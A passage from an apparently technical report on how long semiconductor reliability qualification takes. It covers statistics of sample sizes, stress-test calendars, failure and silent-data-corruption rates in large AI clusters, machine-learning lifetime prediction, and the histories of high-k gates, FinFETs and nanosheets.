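Light-emitting and light-sensing parts for cars have a separate standard with its own failure criteria, the Automotive Electronics Council's *Failure Mechanism Based Stress Test Qualification for Optoelectronic Semiconductors in Automotive Applications* (2020). Lasers usually fade before they stop working, so the maker and the customer have to agree how much lost light counts as a failure. A laser that loses 2 percent of its original output every 1,000 hours reaches a 10 percent limit after 5,000 hours and a 20 percent limit after 10,000. Makers of telecommunications lasers commonly run ageing tests for 2,000 to 5,000 hours, or 12 to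 30 weeks. A computer that used light would probably have to pass such tests in addition to those for its electronics.

### What 231 chips can show

If a share $p$ of all chips would fail a test, the chance that 231 chips all pass is $(1-p)^{231}$. Setting this to 10 percent gives the largest $p$ that the result leaves plausible at 90 percent confidence:

$$(1-p)^{231} = 0.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.1^{1/231} \approx 1\%$$

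If 77 chips from each of three lots all pass, the manufacturer can be 90 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of its chips would fail. Supporting the same claim takes a total of 389 chips if one fails and 668 if three fail. The reduced sample of 77 for expensive parts supports only the claim that fewer than 3 percent would fail.

To turn this into a failure rate in normal use, engineers multiply the number of chips $n$ by the test hours $t$ and the acceleration factor. With no failures, the upper limit at confidence $C$ is

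$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{n \times t \times AF} = \frac{0.916}{231 \times 1{,}000 \times 78} \approx 51 \text{ failures per billion hours}$$

for 60 percent confidence and a factor of 78. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that would be 45 failures a year. Sixty percent is a lenient standard, because if the true rate were 51, the test would still end without a failure 40 percent of the time. At 90 percent confidence the limit rises to 128. It also depends heavily on how hot the chips run. At 85 °C, where the factor is only 9.8, the same test supports a limit of about 405 failures per billion hours at 60 percent confidence. JEDEC warns that predicting failure rates usually takes larger samples than qualification does.

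The formula assumes that a chip is equally likely to fail in every hour of its life, so testing 1,000 chips for 100 hours counts the same as testing 100 chips for 1,000. But wear makes failure more likely as a chip ages. Suppose every chip fails in its fifth year through a mechanism with an acceleration factor of only 22. A 1,000-hour test then represents about 2.5 years of use, so all 231 chips pass. If the manufacturer tested 23,100 chips, they would also pass, and the formula would give a limit of 0.5 failures per billion hours even though every chip would fail in its fifth year.

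Testing more chips can shorten the test if engineers know how the failure rate changes over time. If the number of failures by time $t$ is proportional to $t^\beta$, the number of chips $n$ has to increase enough to keep $n\,t^\beta$ the same. Halving the 1,000-hour test raises the sample from 231 chips to 462 if $\beta$ is 1, but to 1,848 if $\beta$ is 3. For a new device, engineers don't know $\beta$ until some chips have failed. IEC (2021) bases its guideline on this kind of calculation, which uses the Weibull distribution, and lets manufacturers choose their sample sizes to reduce cost.

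Tests for early failures need the largest samples. To show with 60 percent confidence that fewer than 1,000 chips per million fail in the first months, a manufacturer must test 916 chips without a failure. Showing fewer than 100 per million takes 9,163 chips. At a yield of 1.8 percent, it takes about 700 wafers to produce 916 working dies of 8 square centimetres each, so a process with very low yield can hardly complete this test for large chips.

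### Building the calendar

The 42 days of stress testing are only part of the qualification. For most tests, JEDEC requires chips from at least three nonconsecutive lots, to show how much the results vary. The following estimate assumes a 120-day wafer cycle and lots started two weeks apart.

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Making the first lot | 120 |
| Waiting for the third lot | 28 |
| Packaging and first measurements | 28 |
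| 1,000 hours of stress | 42 |
| Interruptions to measure the chips | 4 |
| Final measurements, analysis and report | 14 |
| Total | 236 |

The stress tests run in parallel, so the slowest one determines how long they take together, and that may be temperature cycling. TopLine's *Qual Flow Chart for AEC-Q101* (2011) allows 102 days for 1,000 cycles, or about ten cycles a day. At that rate 700 cycles take ten weeks, but a chamber that runs 48 cycles a day finishes them in about two. The same chart allows six days for a 96-hour test, so handling and measurement add 50% to the test time.

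The stress test takes six weeks, or 18 percent of the 236 days. Instant analysis might save ten days, or 4 percent. Cutting the wafer cycle from 120 days to the 50 that Rapidus promises would save 70 days, more than eliminating the stress test would. The minimum time is about three months: five to seven weeks to make wafers without queues, one week for packaging and six weeks for the stress test.

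### When qualification takes years

By this estimate, qualification takes about eight months if the first attempt succeeds, or less than four months from the day the first wafers are finished. This is shorter than the years people often cite. TSMC's estimate of one to two years for a customer's chip also includes the build-up to high-volume production.

The delay from a failure depends on what failed. If the package cracks, the company can repackage existing dies and repeat the tests in about three months. If the transistors wear out too soon, engineers have to change the process and make new wafers. If finding the cause takes four weeks each time, a second attempt brings the total to 500 days and a third to 764, just over two years. Faster diagnosis could save most of those four weeks each time, whereas anticipating the second fault would avoid the third attempt and save almost nine months.

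Qualification also takes longer if there is no accepted lifetime model for the device. The ageing tests at 100 °C described earlier took 16 to 47 weeks. If the company waits for the longest of them before it starts its qualification lots, and then has one serious failure, the total is about two years and three months. If a memory must be shown to survive $10^{15}$ writes per cell, that test alone takes more than three years. "Years" is therefore a fair estimate for many new devices, but too long for a new design on an established process.

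### Starting production before the tests finish

A company can start volume production before it has the test results. In the calendar above, 116 days pass between the first finished lot and the final report, and an ordinary wafer takes 120 days to make. If the company starts its volume wafers when the first lot is finished, they will be ready four days after the report, about four months sooner than if it had waited for the results.

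If a qualification test fails, the company may have to scrap the wafers it has already started. If it starts 5,000 wafers at $20,000 each, and there is a 10 percent chance that a failed test makes them all worthless, the expected loss is $10 million. A company with customers waiting for AI processors would probably accept that risk, because four months of extra sales are worth far more, but the maker of a cheap chip might not.

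Shipping chips before the tests finish passes some of the risk to the customer, but the chips under test age faster than those in use. One week of testing is equivalent to 69 days of operation at 85 °C. By the time the first shipped chips are 69 days old, the 1,000-hour test has finished and covers more than a year of operation. If a fault appears in testing, the manufacturer can usually warn customers before their chips are old enough to develop it. This depends on having the right acceleration factor, the ratio of operating time to test time, which is least certain for a new device.

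### Shorter lives and tailored tests

Customers can also accept a shorter life. The times below are for a test at 125 °C that covers the whole required life of a chip running continuously at 85 °C, with an activation energy of 0.7 eV.

| Required life | Test time |
|---|---|
| 11 years | 410 days |
| 5 years | 186 days |
| 3 years | 112 days |

An AI company that expects to replace its processors after three to five years has little reason to pay for proof that they would last 11 years. Its suppliers may still test for longer because they sell the same process to other customers.

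When the conditions of use are known, JEDEC prefers tests designed for them, called knowledge-based qualification, to its default list. If engineers know that a higher voltage speeds up the relevant damage fivefold without causing a new kind of damage, the three-year test takes 22 days instead of 112. They need a good lifetime model to justify the shorter test, so an established transistor benefits more than a new device.

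### Data centres that replace failed chips

A data centre can tolerate more chip failures than a car can, because its staff can replace a failed processor overnight. If its owner accepts that 2 percent of chips fail each year, the limit is about 2,300 failures per billion device-hours. By the earlier formula, with an acceleration factor of 78, 231 chips would have to survive only 22 hours of testing to support that limit at 60 percent confidence. But a one-day test provides almost no evidence about wear in the third year, so tolerating random failures mainly reduces the number of chips a manufacturer has to test. To save much time, the owner also has to accept uncertainty about wear.

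Owners of large AI clusters already tolerate frequent failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta training job on about 32,000 graphics processors that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Hardware caused 78 percent of them. Memory attached to the processors was the largest cause, at 22.9 percent, while faulty computation in the processors accounted for 7.4 percent.

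With eight processors per server, that 7.4 percent comes to almost 900 interruptions per billion processor-hours. This is far above the limit of 51 from the standard calculation, and about twice the limit of 405 for a chip at 85 °C. The comparison is rough, because one faulty processor can interrupt a job several times. IBM also had high hardware failure rates, at 2 to 5 percent a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). But some interruptions leave the hardware usable. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7 percent of failures.

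Newer hardware isn't always more reliable. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) compares NVIDIA's A100 and the newer H100 over 11.7 million processor-hours. Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per H100 as per A100. *Leto* suggests the H100's larger memory may be the reason, but that memory was only 2.4 times as large, so errors per gigabyte also rose by about a third.

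The time lost to failures depends on how quickly the job recovers. Meta's job on 32,000 processors lost 3 to 5 percent of its time. For 100,000 processors, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, while *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of 30 minutes. If a failure every 18 minutes stops the whole cluster for ten minutes, as in Meta's tests, only 44 percent of the time is productive. Salpekar and colleagues let the other processors continue while the affected group restarted, which cut the stoppage to three minutes and raised productive time to 80 percent.

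Such software makes less reliable chips usable, but the cluster loses time recovering from each failure. If a new device doubled the failure rate, a failure would occur every nine minutes. A cluster that needed ten minutes to recover would make no progress, and one that needed three would lose a third of its time. The device would have to be considerably faster or cheaper to make up for that.

### Silent data corruption

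Failed chips can be replaced only if someone notices that they have failed. In silent data corruption, a chip gives a wrong answer without any error message. Meta (2025) reports that this now affects about one device in a thousand, and that some devices begin to fail Meta's checks only after months of use. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, 2025) attributes the problem to defective chips that pass manufacturing tests.

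A standard qualification is unlikely to reveal a defect that causes silent data corruption. If one chip in a thousand has such a defect, a sample of 231 has a 21 percent chance of including one, and the test must then trigger the error. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, found that the usual synthetic tests missed more than 60 percent of defective processors at ByteDance. If qualification tests do no better, the chance of detecting the defect is below 9 percent.

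Zheng and colleagues studied 23 of these processors in detail. Some made errors only in particular operations or with numbers in a certain range. When the researchers repeated the computation that had revealed the fault, one processor might fail every time and another only once in 100 million attempts. Error correction in the memory didn't help, because the faults were in the circuits that do the arithmetic.

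Burn-in before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases. Another quarter appeared within two months, 10 percent within six months and 40 percent after about a year. Zheng and colleagues conclude that ageing is the main cause, and the error rates of affected processors usually rose over time. But the dates are those of first detection, so some defects may have been there from the start.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a second ByteDance project, which checked computations during 35 million processor-hours of training and found 13 faulty processors. That is about 370 per billion processor-hours, or almost one a day in a cluster of 100,000 processors. The faulty processors caused 18 incidents, only three of which led to a visible failure. Thirteen of the incidents occurred in the first half of the period and five in the second, after the company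 had removed many of the faulty processors, so the long-run rate may be lower.

The manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, found the fault in only two of eight bad machines. All eight had passed stress tests before entering service, which made this a hard sample, and Lei and colleagues cite a detection rate of about 70 percent elsewhere. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), one reason such chips get through is that training works the hardware so hard that it can activate defects that factory stress tests miss.

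Hidden errors can waste a lot of time even when they are rare. In Meta's job on 32,000 processors, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days. If nobody notices the error, a company may keep training a damaged model for weeks.

Data centres can do some of the testing while the chips are in service. Meta runs dedicated tests on its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Lei and colleagues built a system that checks computations during training and slows the training by only 0.86 percent. An owner with such checks could reasonably accept a new digital chip with a shorter test record.

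These checks would be harder to use on analog devices. Lei and colleagues confirm an error by comparing two runs of the same computation bit by bit, which works only if a healthy chip gives exactly the same answer every time. A memristor array's answers vary slightly between runs, so its owner would have to decide how large a difference counts as a fault, and would miss any smaller errors.

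## Predicting device lifetime with machine learning

Engineers could stop a stress test early if they could predict its result from the first few days. Researchers have published many machine-learned models of ageing, often with impressive speedups, but most reduce computing time rather than testing time.

| Use of the model | Input | What it can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating known damage faster | Design and operating conditions | Computing |
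| Predicting drift | First hours or days of a stress test | Qualification and ageing tests |
| Finding weak chips | Results of production tests | Burn-in before shipment |

### Simulating known damage faster

Designers simulate ageing to check that the wires and transistors of a new chip will last. For metal migration they often use Korhonen's equation, which describes how mechanical stress builds up in a wire as the current pushes atoms along it:

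$$F = \kappa\left(\beta j + \frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial x}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial t} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the stress at position $x$ and time $t$, $j$ is the current density, $\beta j$ is the current's push on the atoms, $\kappa$ measures how easily the atoms move, and $F$ is proportional to their net flow. The growing stress pushes the atoms back. Where the two pushes balance, $F$ is zero and migration stops.

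An ordinary neural network learns only from examples. Training a physics-informed network also penalises predictions that break a known law. In the usual version, the computer differentiates the predicted stress, inserts the derivatives into the equation and measures how far the two sides differ. Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + w\,L_{\text{physics}}$$

where $L_{\text{data}}$ is the error on the examples, $L_{\text{physics}}$ the mismatch in the equation and $w$ the weight given to it. The network needs fewer examples because the equation also constrains it at places and times for which there are no data.

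Stoikos, Pathania and Floros (2026) use a lighter version in *A Physics-Guided Transformer Framework for Electromigration Analysis in Multi-Segment Interconnects*. They penalise jumps in stress where two pieces of wire meet, and any flow of atoms through the blocked ends of a wire, where $\partial\sigma/\partial x$ must equal $-\beta j$. They trained the network on a conventional solver's results for wires in six IBM benchmark designs. On other wires from the same designs, the network predicted the stress after 5, 10 and 20 years with an error of 4 to 8 percent, and ran 370 to 2,460 times faster than the solver.

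The solver was already quick, however. It took 0.39 seconds per wire for the largest wires in one design, so all 23,595 wires would take at most about two and a half hours. The network would take 13 seconds, but the researchers first had to train it on the solver's results for 41 percent of those wires. They did not test any physical wires.

Speedups for threshold drift are larger. *Accelerating NBTI Aging Evaluation via Physics-Aware Graph Attention Networks* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on nearly 10,000 simulated samples of one type of transistor, with up to 1,000 seconds of stress. The network predicts a transistor's current at 50 gate voltages in 3 milliseconds, about 17,000 times faster than the simulator, with an average error of 1.27 percent. The samples were divided at random, so the test set probably included transistors that were in the training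 set at other ages. The test set had no transistors from other processes and no real transistors.

Adding physics can also improve accuracy. *Physics-informed AI Accelerated Retention Analysis of Ferroelectric Vertical NAND* (2026) reports an error more than 40 percent lower than that of a network trained on data alone, whose predictions contained ripples that no real device would show. *BPINN-EM-Post* (2025) adds uncertainty estimates to predictions of how stress develops in a wire after a void forms.

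Such tools could save months by helping designers avoid a failed qualification. But engineers still have to measure activation energies and other constants on real devices, which is the slow part.

### How far early drift can be extrapolated

To shorten a stress test, a model has to predict later measurements from earlier ones. Suppose a transistor's threshold drifts as $A\,t^n$, has moved by 10 millivolts after $10^5$ seconds (28 hours), and may move by 30 before the circuit becomes too slow. Its life is then

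$$t_{\text{life}} = 10^5 \times 3^{1/n} \text{ seconds}$$

An exponent of 0.15 gives a lifetime of 4.8 years, and an exponent of 0.20 gives 0.8 years. The two curves stay close together for a long time.

| Time under stress | Drift if $n$ = 0.15 | Drift if $n$ = 0.20 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.2 mV | 3.1 mV | 1.1 mV |
| 1 hour | 6.1 mV | 5.1 mV | 0.9 mV |
| 28 hours | 10.0 mV | 10.0 mV | 0 |
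| 12 days | 14.1 mV | 15.8 mV | 1.7 mV |
| 1,000 hours | 17.1 mV | 20.5 mV | 3.4 mV |

During the first 28 hours, the curves never differ by more than 1.1 millivolts. If each reading has a random error of 1 millivolt, one transistor is not enough to tell them apart. Engineers could identify the right exponent about 95 percent of the time by averaging about 11 transistors, with readings at 5 minutes and 28 hours. With readings at 28 hours and 1,000 hours instead, they would need only four or five transistors but would have to wait 40 days longer.

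Estimating a lifetime is harder than choosing between two exponents. With 11 transistors, the estimate of 4.8 years could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Reducing the standard error to 20 percent would take about 160 transistors, but the test would still fit within 28 hours. If the power law were exact and all the transistors aged alike, a day of testing would be enough to estimate the lifetime without machine learning.

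### Predictions on real transistors

Real drift often departs from a simple power law. Brown, Tok and colleagues (2023), in *A Pragmatic Model to Predict Future Device Aging*, explain this by adding up four effects. A new transistor already contains some defects that trap electrons and others that trap holes (places where an electron is missing). These fill up quickly and then stop changing. Stress creates more defects of both types, and their effects keep growing:

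$$\Delta V_{\text{th}} = C_e\,t^{n_e} + C_h\,t^{n_h} + S_e + S_h$$

The constants $S_e$ and $S_h$ describe the original defects, and the other two terms describe the new ones. Trapped electrons raise the threshold and trapped holes lower it, so the two effects partly cancel. To separate them, the researchers interrupted the stress, measured the threshold, applied a voltage that emptied the hole traps in ten seconds, and measured again.

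The researchers fitted the model to at most 100 seconds of stress and predicted the drift up to 100,000 seconds. The typical error was 3 millivolts on transistors comparable to a 22 nm process, 3 millivolts on a commercial 28 nm process and 6 millivolts on a 45 nm process. It rose to 10 millivolts at room temperature and 16 millivolts under very heavy stress. The method worked on all three processes, but they had to fit new constants for each. An error of 3 millivolts matters a great deal if the drift limit is 30 millivolts, because drift 10 percent above the prediction nearly halves the lifetime.

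Brown and colleagues also fitted all the constants at once to the total drift, without separating the effects. This matched the first 100 seconds slightly better but predicted the later drift badly. A neural network that learns only from total drift could fail the same way, so a close fit to past data is poor evidence that it can extrapolate.

The researchers expect that 100,000 seconds of data would allow predictions about ten years ahead. Their results support a thousandfold extrapolation, which from 100,000 seconds reaches only 3.2 years. In their one test of extrapolating to a lower voltage, a model fitted at 1.5 to 1.8 volts predicted the drift at 1.2 volts well, but they had no measurements at the normal 0.9 volts.

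A more modest approach is to predict only the result of the standard test. Chanawala (2022), in *Methodology to forecast a BTI-induced accelerated aging test result*, ran programmable chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours and tracked the speed of small test circuits on them. An ageing model fitted to about the first 400 hours forecast the final slowdown to within 3 percent, so stopping the test at that point would save about 25 days.

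This accuracy is less impressive than it seems because drift slows down so much. With an exponent of 0.17, drift grows by only 17 percent between 400 and 1,000 hours. A 3 percent error over that interval means the exponent is off by about 0.03, which could reduce a predicted life of 4.8 years to 1.4 years. The method can therefore replace the last part of the test, but it can't reliably predict lifetime.

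Machine learning could help most where no simple formula fits. In *Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM)-Based Modeling of Negative Bias Temperature Instability (NBTI)*, Gencer, Xhafa and colleagues model drift in 40 nm transistors with a recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences of measurements. *Physics-informed Neural Network Approach for Early Degradation Trajectory Prediction* adds a physics penalty to such a network to shorten fatigue tests of power-electronics modules, using data from 18 devices.

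In *Machine learning for lifetime prediction of electronic devices*, Ge (2025) tested a network that predicts the remaining life of individual gallium nitride transistors. Ge trained the network on all but one group of test conditions, then used it to predict the group left out. This is a harder and better test than a random split, which leaves nearly identical cases in the training and test sets. A chipmaker would want the same test with a whole manufacturing process left out.

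Even a perfect forecast of the operating life test would not shorten qualification unless engineers also shortened the hot storage test, which runs at the same time and also takes 1,000 hours. Forecasting could save more time for a new device that needs long ageing tests at moderate temperatures. If 40 percent of the data were enough for these tests too, the 47-week test at 100 °C described earlier would take about 19 weeks.

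### Finding weak chips

Burn-in, which screens out chips that would fail early, usually takes 24 to 48 hours. A model that picks out the weak chips could make burn-in unnecessary for the rest.

Yin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffuse to Detect*, tried this on 6,255 automotive chips that the Dutch company NXP makes on a 16 nm process. They had 1,158 electrical measurements for each chip, and seven of the chips had hidden defects. They trained a neural network on half of the healthy chips to learn how the measurements normally vary together, then used it to rank the remaining chips by how unusual they were. With a cutoff that rejected 5 percent of the healthy chips, the network caught three of the seven defective ones. None of the 21 other methods tried on these chips caught more than one.

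At that setting, the factory would discard about 156 good chips to remove three bad ones. It could instead send all the chips it flags to burn-in, and 95 percent of chips would still skip that step. With only seven defects, the true detection rate could be anywhere between 10 and 82 percent. The network with three layers caught three defects, but the one-layer version caught none, the two-layer version two and the four-layer version one. Some of the advantage may therefore be luck. The test chips were the same product as the training chips, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works on another process.

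A manufacturer can also use predicted drift to set stricter limits in production tests. If a threshold voltage can be at most 30 millivolts from its target and the model predicts that ageing will shift it by 20, a new chip should be within 10 millivolts of the target. *Quality Control of Lifetime Drift in Discrete Electrical Parameters in Semiconductor Devices* (2025) calculates limits that reject as few good chips as possible, using data from accelerated stress tests that the manufacturer has to run first.

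### Why a model might not replace the test

A failure mechanism that becomes important later may be undetectable in early data. Suppose the transistor with the exponent of 0.15 has a second kind of damage that grows in proportion to time. After 28 hours this damage contributes only 0.1 millivolts, far less than the error of a single reading. It contributes 3.6 millivolts after 1,000 hours and 10 millivolts after 116 days, when the total reaches the 30-millivolt limit. The transistor therefore lasts less than four months instead of 4.8 years.

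A 1,000-hour test would reveal the problem, because the drift would be 20.7 millivolts instead of the expected 17.1. A model trained on only the first 28 hours would almost certainly miss it. Building the first mechanism's equation into the model would make it even less likely to detect the problem, because training would then penalise any prediction that departed from the equation.

Small samples also contain few of the rare early failures that matter most to customers. If 23 chips in a million fail early, a sample of 231 has a 0.5 percent chance of including one. A model can't learn to recognize these chips from a sample that has none. To show with 90 percent confidence that the rate is below 23 per million, a manufacturer would have to test about 100,150 chips without a failure, according to *Prediction of the Number of Defectives in a Production Batch* (Ahmed, Baraldi and colleagues,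 2023).

Ahmed and colleagues, one of whom works for the German chipmaker Infineon, tried to predict burn-in failures from measurements taken during production. Their model predicted the right number of failures for 45 percent of 600 simulated batches. It was right about four times as often for batches without failures as for batches with failures, which are the ones a manufacturer most needs to find. This works out at roughly 72 and 18 percent respectively.

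### What can justify a shorter test

These objections show that a model can't extract information missing from its data. But the standard test also misses failure mechanisms that start after it ends, and its 231 chips are too few to reveal very rare defects. In practice, a shorter test should be judged by whether it can detect as many problems as the full one when combined with other evidence.

Better physical models can provide some of that evidence. Chipmakers briefly apply a high voltage to new chips to break weak gate insulators before shipment. In *Stress Aware Quiescent Current Test Optimization*, Shrivastava, Gunnes and colleagues (2025) worked out how long the voltage has to stay on. They treat a defect as a thin spot in the insulator and calculate the thickness at which it would only just survive the required life, which is at least ten years for a car. The stress then only has to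 last long enough to break a spot that thin. Older models based on the electric field don't work for such thin films, so the team used the current that leaks through the film, which depends strongly on its thickness.

The new model cut the stress time by a factor of 1,000. Some weak insulators still escaped detection, partly because the test signals did not stress every transistor. The share of transistors under stress was 6.2 percent lower than the test software had reported, and better signals reduced the number of escapes by 10 percent. This screening is much shorter than qualification, so reducing the stress time mainly saves money. Still, it shows how engineers can use a physical model to justify much less stress.

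More sensitive measurements help as well. Reducing the error of each reading from 1 millivolt to 0.1 millivolts has the same effect on random error as testing 100 times as many transistors. Engineers can also measure something that responds more directly to new damage. Brown and colleagues tracked how sharply their transistors switched on, which reveals new defects at the surface of the silicon.

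Data from related devices can supply information that a short test lacks. If all earlier versions of a process had exponents between 0.15 and 0.17, the transistor in the example should last between 2.0 and 4.8 years, and an exponent of 0.20 would be surprising. Older versions have also been in use for years, so late failure mechanisms have had time to appear. Machine learning is well suited to combining such records because the devices differ in many ways at once. For example, *Semantic autoencoder for modeling dielectric lifetime distributions* (Yan, 2025) uses physics-based machine learning to model how variations in manufacturing affect the lifetimes of insulators.

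### What evidence would persuade a buyer

The most convincing evidence would be a record of predictions made before the tests finished. A chipmaker could record the model's prediction using only the first 400 hours of data, then let the test run to 1,000 hours. The record should cover new lots, new products and at least one process that the model was not trained on. If the model gives 90 percent ranges, about nine in ten results should fall inside them.

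Most products pass qualification, so a model that always predicted a pass would usually be right. A buyer should therefore ask how many of the failures the short test caught. To show with 90 percent confidence that it misses fewer than one failure in ten, the test would have to catch all of 22 failures. If one qualification in ten fails, collecting that many takes about 220 qualifications. A chipmaker could speed this up by deliberately making devices with thin insulators or narrow wires, but these would test the model only on known weaknesses.

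NXP wanted to stop burning in most of its packaged automotive chips and rely instead on high-voltage tests of whole wafers, baking, and software that picks out unusual chips. Chen He, a senior director at NXP and one of Yin's co-authors, said that convincing customers took several years and large volumes of test data (Semiconductor Engineering's *Easing the stress for package level burn in*). He said that hundreds of millions of chips shipped since then have shown better quality at lower cost. This is the company's own account, but car makers are demanding customers, and they did accept the change.

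A standards body would probably want such results from several companies, and would want failed devices examined to confirm that the short and full tests cause the same damage. A single buyer can decide sooner, especially a data-centre owner who can monitor the chips in service and replace them. The first generation of a new device has no record of successful predictions, so it will probably need the long tests, and its results could then justify shorter tests for the second.

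## How long earlier new devices took to reach volume production

Long ageing tests add months to the development of a new device, but most new devices have taken many years to reach customers. The table below helps show what took so long in six cases. The first working device is the earliest one that resembled the eventual product. The full-process demonstration is the first public showing of a working chip made with the process meant for production, or with a research process where marked. Simpler circuits and test arrays often came years earlier.

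| Device | First working device | Full-process demonstration | First volume product | Years from device to product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-k metal-gate transistor | Mid-2003 | January 2006 | Second half of 2007 | 4 |
| FinFET | 1999 | May 2011 | End of 2011 | 12 |
| Nanosheet transistor | 2006 | June 2017 (research process) | June 2022 | 16 |
| Spin-transfer magnetic memory | 2004 | December 2005 (research process) | 2012 (specialised chip), 2019 (foundry) | 8 or 15 |
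| 3D XPoint memory | 2009 | July 2015 | March 2017, abandoned 2021–2022 | 7 |
| Carbon-nanotube transistor | May 1998 | December 2025 | None yet | 28 so far |

How long a device took to reach production depends partly on the starting date chosen. The first FinFET product came in 2011, 22 years after Hitachi built a forerunner in 1989 and 9 years after Intel disclosed its own version in 2002. A starting date of 1999 gives 12 years. Nanosheets took 32 years from the first transistor with a gate all the way around its channel, but only five from the first process that looked ready for a factory.

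### High-k metal gates

By 2003 Intel had thinned the film of silicon dioxide that insulates a transistor's gate to 1.2 nanometres, about five atoms, and electrons were leaking through it. A material with a higher dielectric constant $k$, which measures how strongly it concentrates an electric field, can be thicker and still let the gate control the channel:

$$t_{\text{new}} = \frac{k_{\text{new}}}{k_{\text{SiO}_2}} \times t_{\text{SiO}_2}$$

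Silicon dioxide has a $k$ of about 4, so a material with a $k$ of 20 could be 6 nanometres thick.

*The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007) describes how Intel found such a material. The company's engineers tested at least eight candidates, using simple capacitors instead of transistors to get results quickly. For two years every candidate worked badly, because electric charge got stuck where the insulator met the gate. The cause was that both deposition methods left tiny gaps in the surface of the films. When the engineers switched to atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, two of the materials became stable.

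Eight materials and three deposition methods make 24 combinations, which would fit on one lot of 25 wafers with one left over for comparison. With hindsight, the team could have done the two years of work in a few months. But it would first have needed a working recipe for each material, and atomic layer deposition was so new that no one used it to make processors.

The first transistors with the new insulators needed too much voltage to turn on, and electrons moved through them slowly. This time, simulations shortened the search. They suggested that vibrations in the insulator were slowing the electrons, and that a metal gate would screen out the vibrations because it holds hundreds of times more electrons than a silicon one. Experiments confirmed this. Intel then needed two metals, one for each type of transistor, but few candidates could survive the heat of a later step. Intel solved this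 by depositing the metals after that step, an approach that many competitors considered too difficult.

Intel made good transistors of both types in mid-2003. By then, according to Semiconductor Digest, Chau's team had worked on the problem for about five years. The team used a three-year-old 130 nm process, which presumably avoided unrelated faults. They still had to make both types on the same wafer, at a third of the size, with acceptable yield and reliability. In late 2004 they had enough data for Intel to commit its 45 nm process to the new transistor. A memory chip with more than a billion transistors worked in January 2006, and the first processors worked a year later.

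Those four years were partly due to Intel's schedule, since it introduced a new process about every two years and had chosen to make the change at 45 nm. Intel was still ahead of the industry's roadmap, which had scheduled 45 nm for 2010.

Intel took two and a half years to get from a good transistor to a working SRAM. Rapidus is now trying to take the same step, and *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) describes the memory cell as a considerably greater challenge than the transistor. Rapidus has gone 16 months without a working cell, which isn't unusual by Intel's example. But Intel was introducing materials nobody had used in a processor before, whereas Rapidus started from a transistor IBM had already developed.

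### FinFETs

A FinFET is a transistor whose channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides, which lets the gate shut off the current more completely than it could from one side. The device began with a 1996 call from DARPA, the US defence research agency, for transistors that would work below 25 nanometres. Chenming Hu of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a proposal in response, as he recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011). His team received the money in 1997 and published a working device in 1999. Intel invited him to visit within months. When people asked him how long the device would take to reach production, he said about ten years.

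He was nearly right. Intel's *New Transistors for 22 Nanometer Chips* (2011) announced the change that May, and Rhodes reported in *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET* (2011) that volume production would begin by the end of the year.

For most of that time chipmakers didn't need the FinFET. Intel kept using flat transistors down to its 32 nm node, with the help of high-k metal gates. In 1996, when chipmakers were making 250 nm transistors, many engineers had doubted that flat ones would work below 100 nm. Faster analysis in 1999 would have brought the FinFET into production sooner only if it had also shown that the new shape was worth its cost several nodes earlier.

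Hu describes two practical obstacles. The first was making every fin the same height and width. The fins in Intel's first products were 8 nanometres wide and 34 high, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, so an error of one nanometre changed the width by an eighth. Hu thought the second obstacle, circuit design, was probably the bigger problem. Designers could make a flat transistor any width, but they had to add whole fins to get more current from a FinFET. Intel had an advantage here because its circuit designers and process engineers worked for the same company.

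Hu's proposal also included a flat transistor built in a silicon film about 5 nanometres thick. It required fewer changes to manufacturing than the FinFET, but in 1996 no supplier could make wafers with such a thin, even film. In about 2009, the French company Soitec announced that it could. Even an engineer with a perfect design would have had to wait about 13 years for the wafer, unless someone could be persuaded to pay for developing it sooner.

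### Nanosheets

The next step was to put the gate all the way round the channel. Ye, Ernst and Khare, who had all worked on this idea, trace it to a device reported in 1990 (*The Last Silicon Transistor*, 2019). By 2003 researchers were using very narrow silicon wires as channels. These leaked little current when the transistor was off but also carried little when it was on.

The current depends on the distance round the channel. For $N$ channels of width $w$ and height $h$, that is

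$$W_{\text{eff}} = 2N(w + h)$$

Three wires measuring 5 by 5 nanometres have a total channel width of 60 nanometres, while three sheets of the same height but 50 nanometres wide have 330. Samsung stacked several channels in 2004, and in 2006 engineers at CEA-Leti, a French research institute, replaced the wires with sheets. In 2017 IBM showed that a stack of sheets could offer more channel width than a FinFET of the same area.

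To make nanosheets, a factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, dissolves the silicon-germanium and coats the exposed silicon on every side. Engineers in France had used the same dissolving method about 20 years earlier for a different transistor. The coating requires atomic layer deposition, which entered processor production with Intel's high-k insulators in 2007. Even if someone had thought of nanosheets in 1990, there would therefore have been no production machine to make them.

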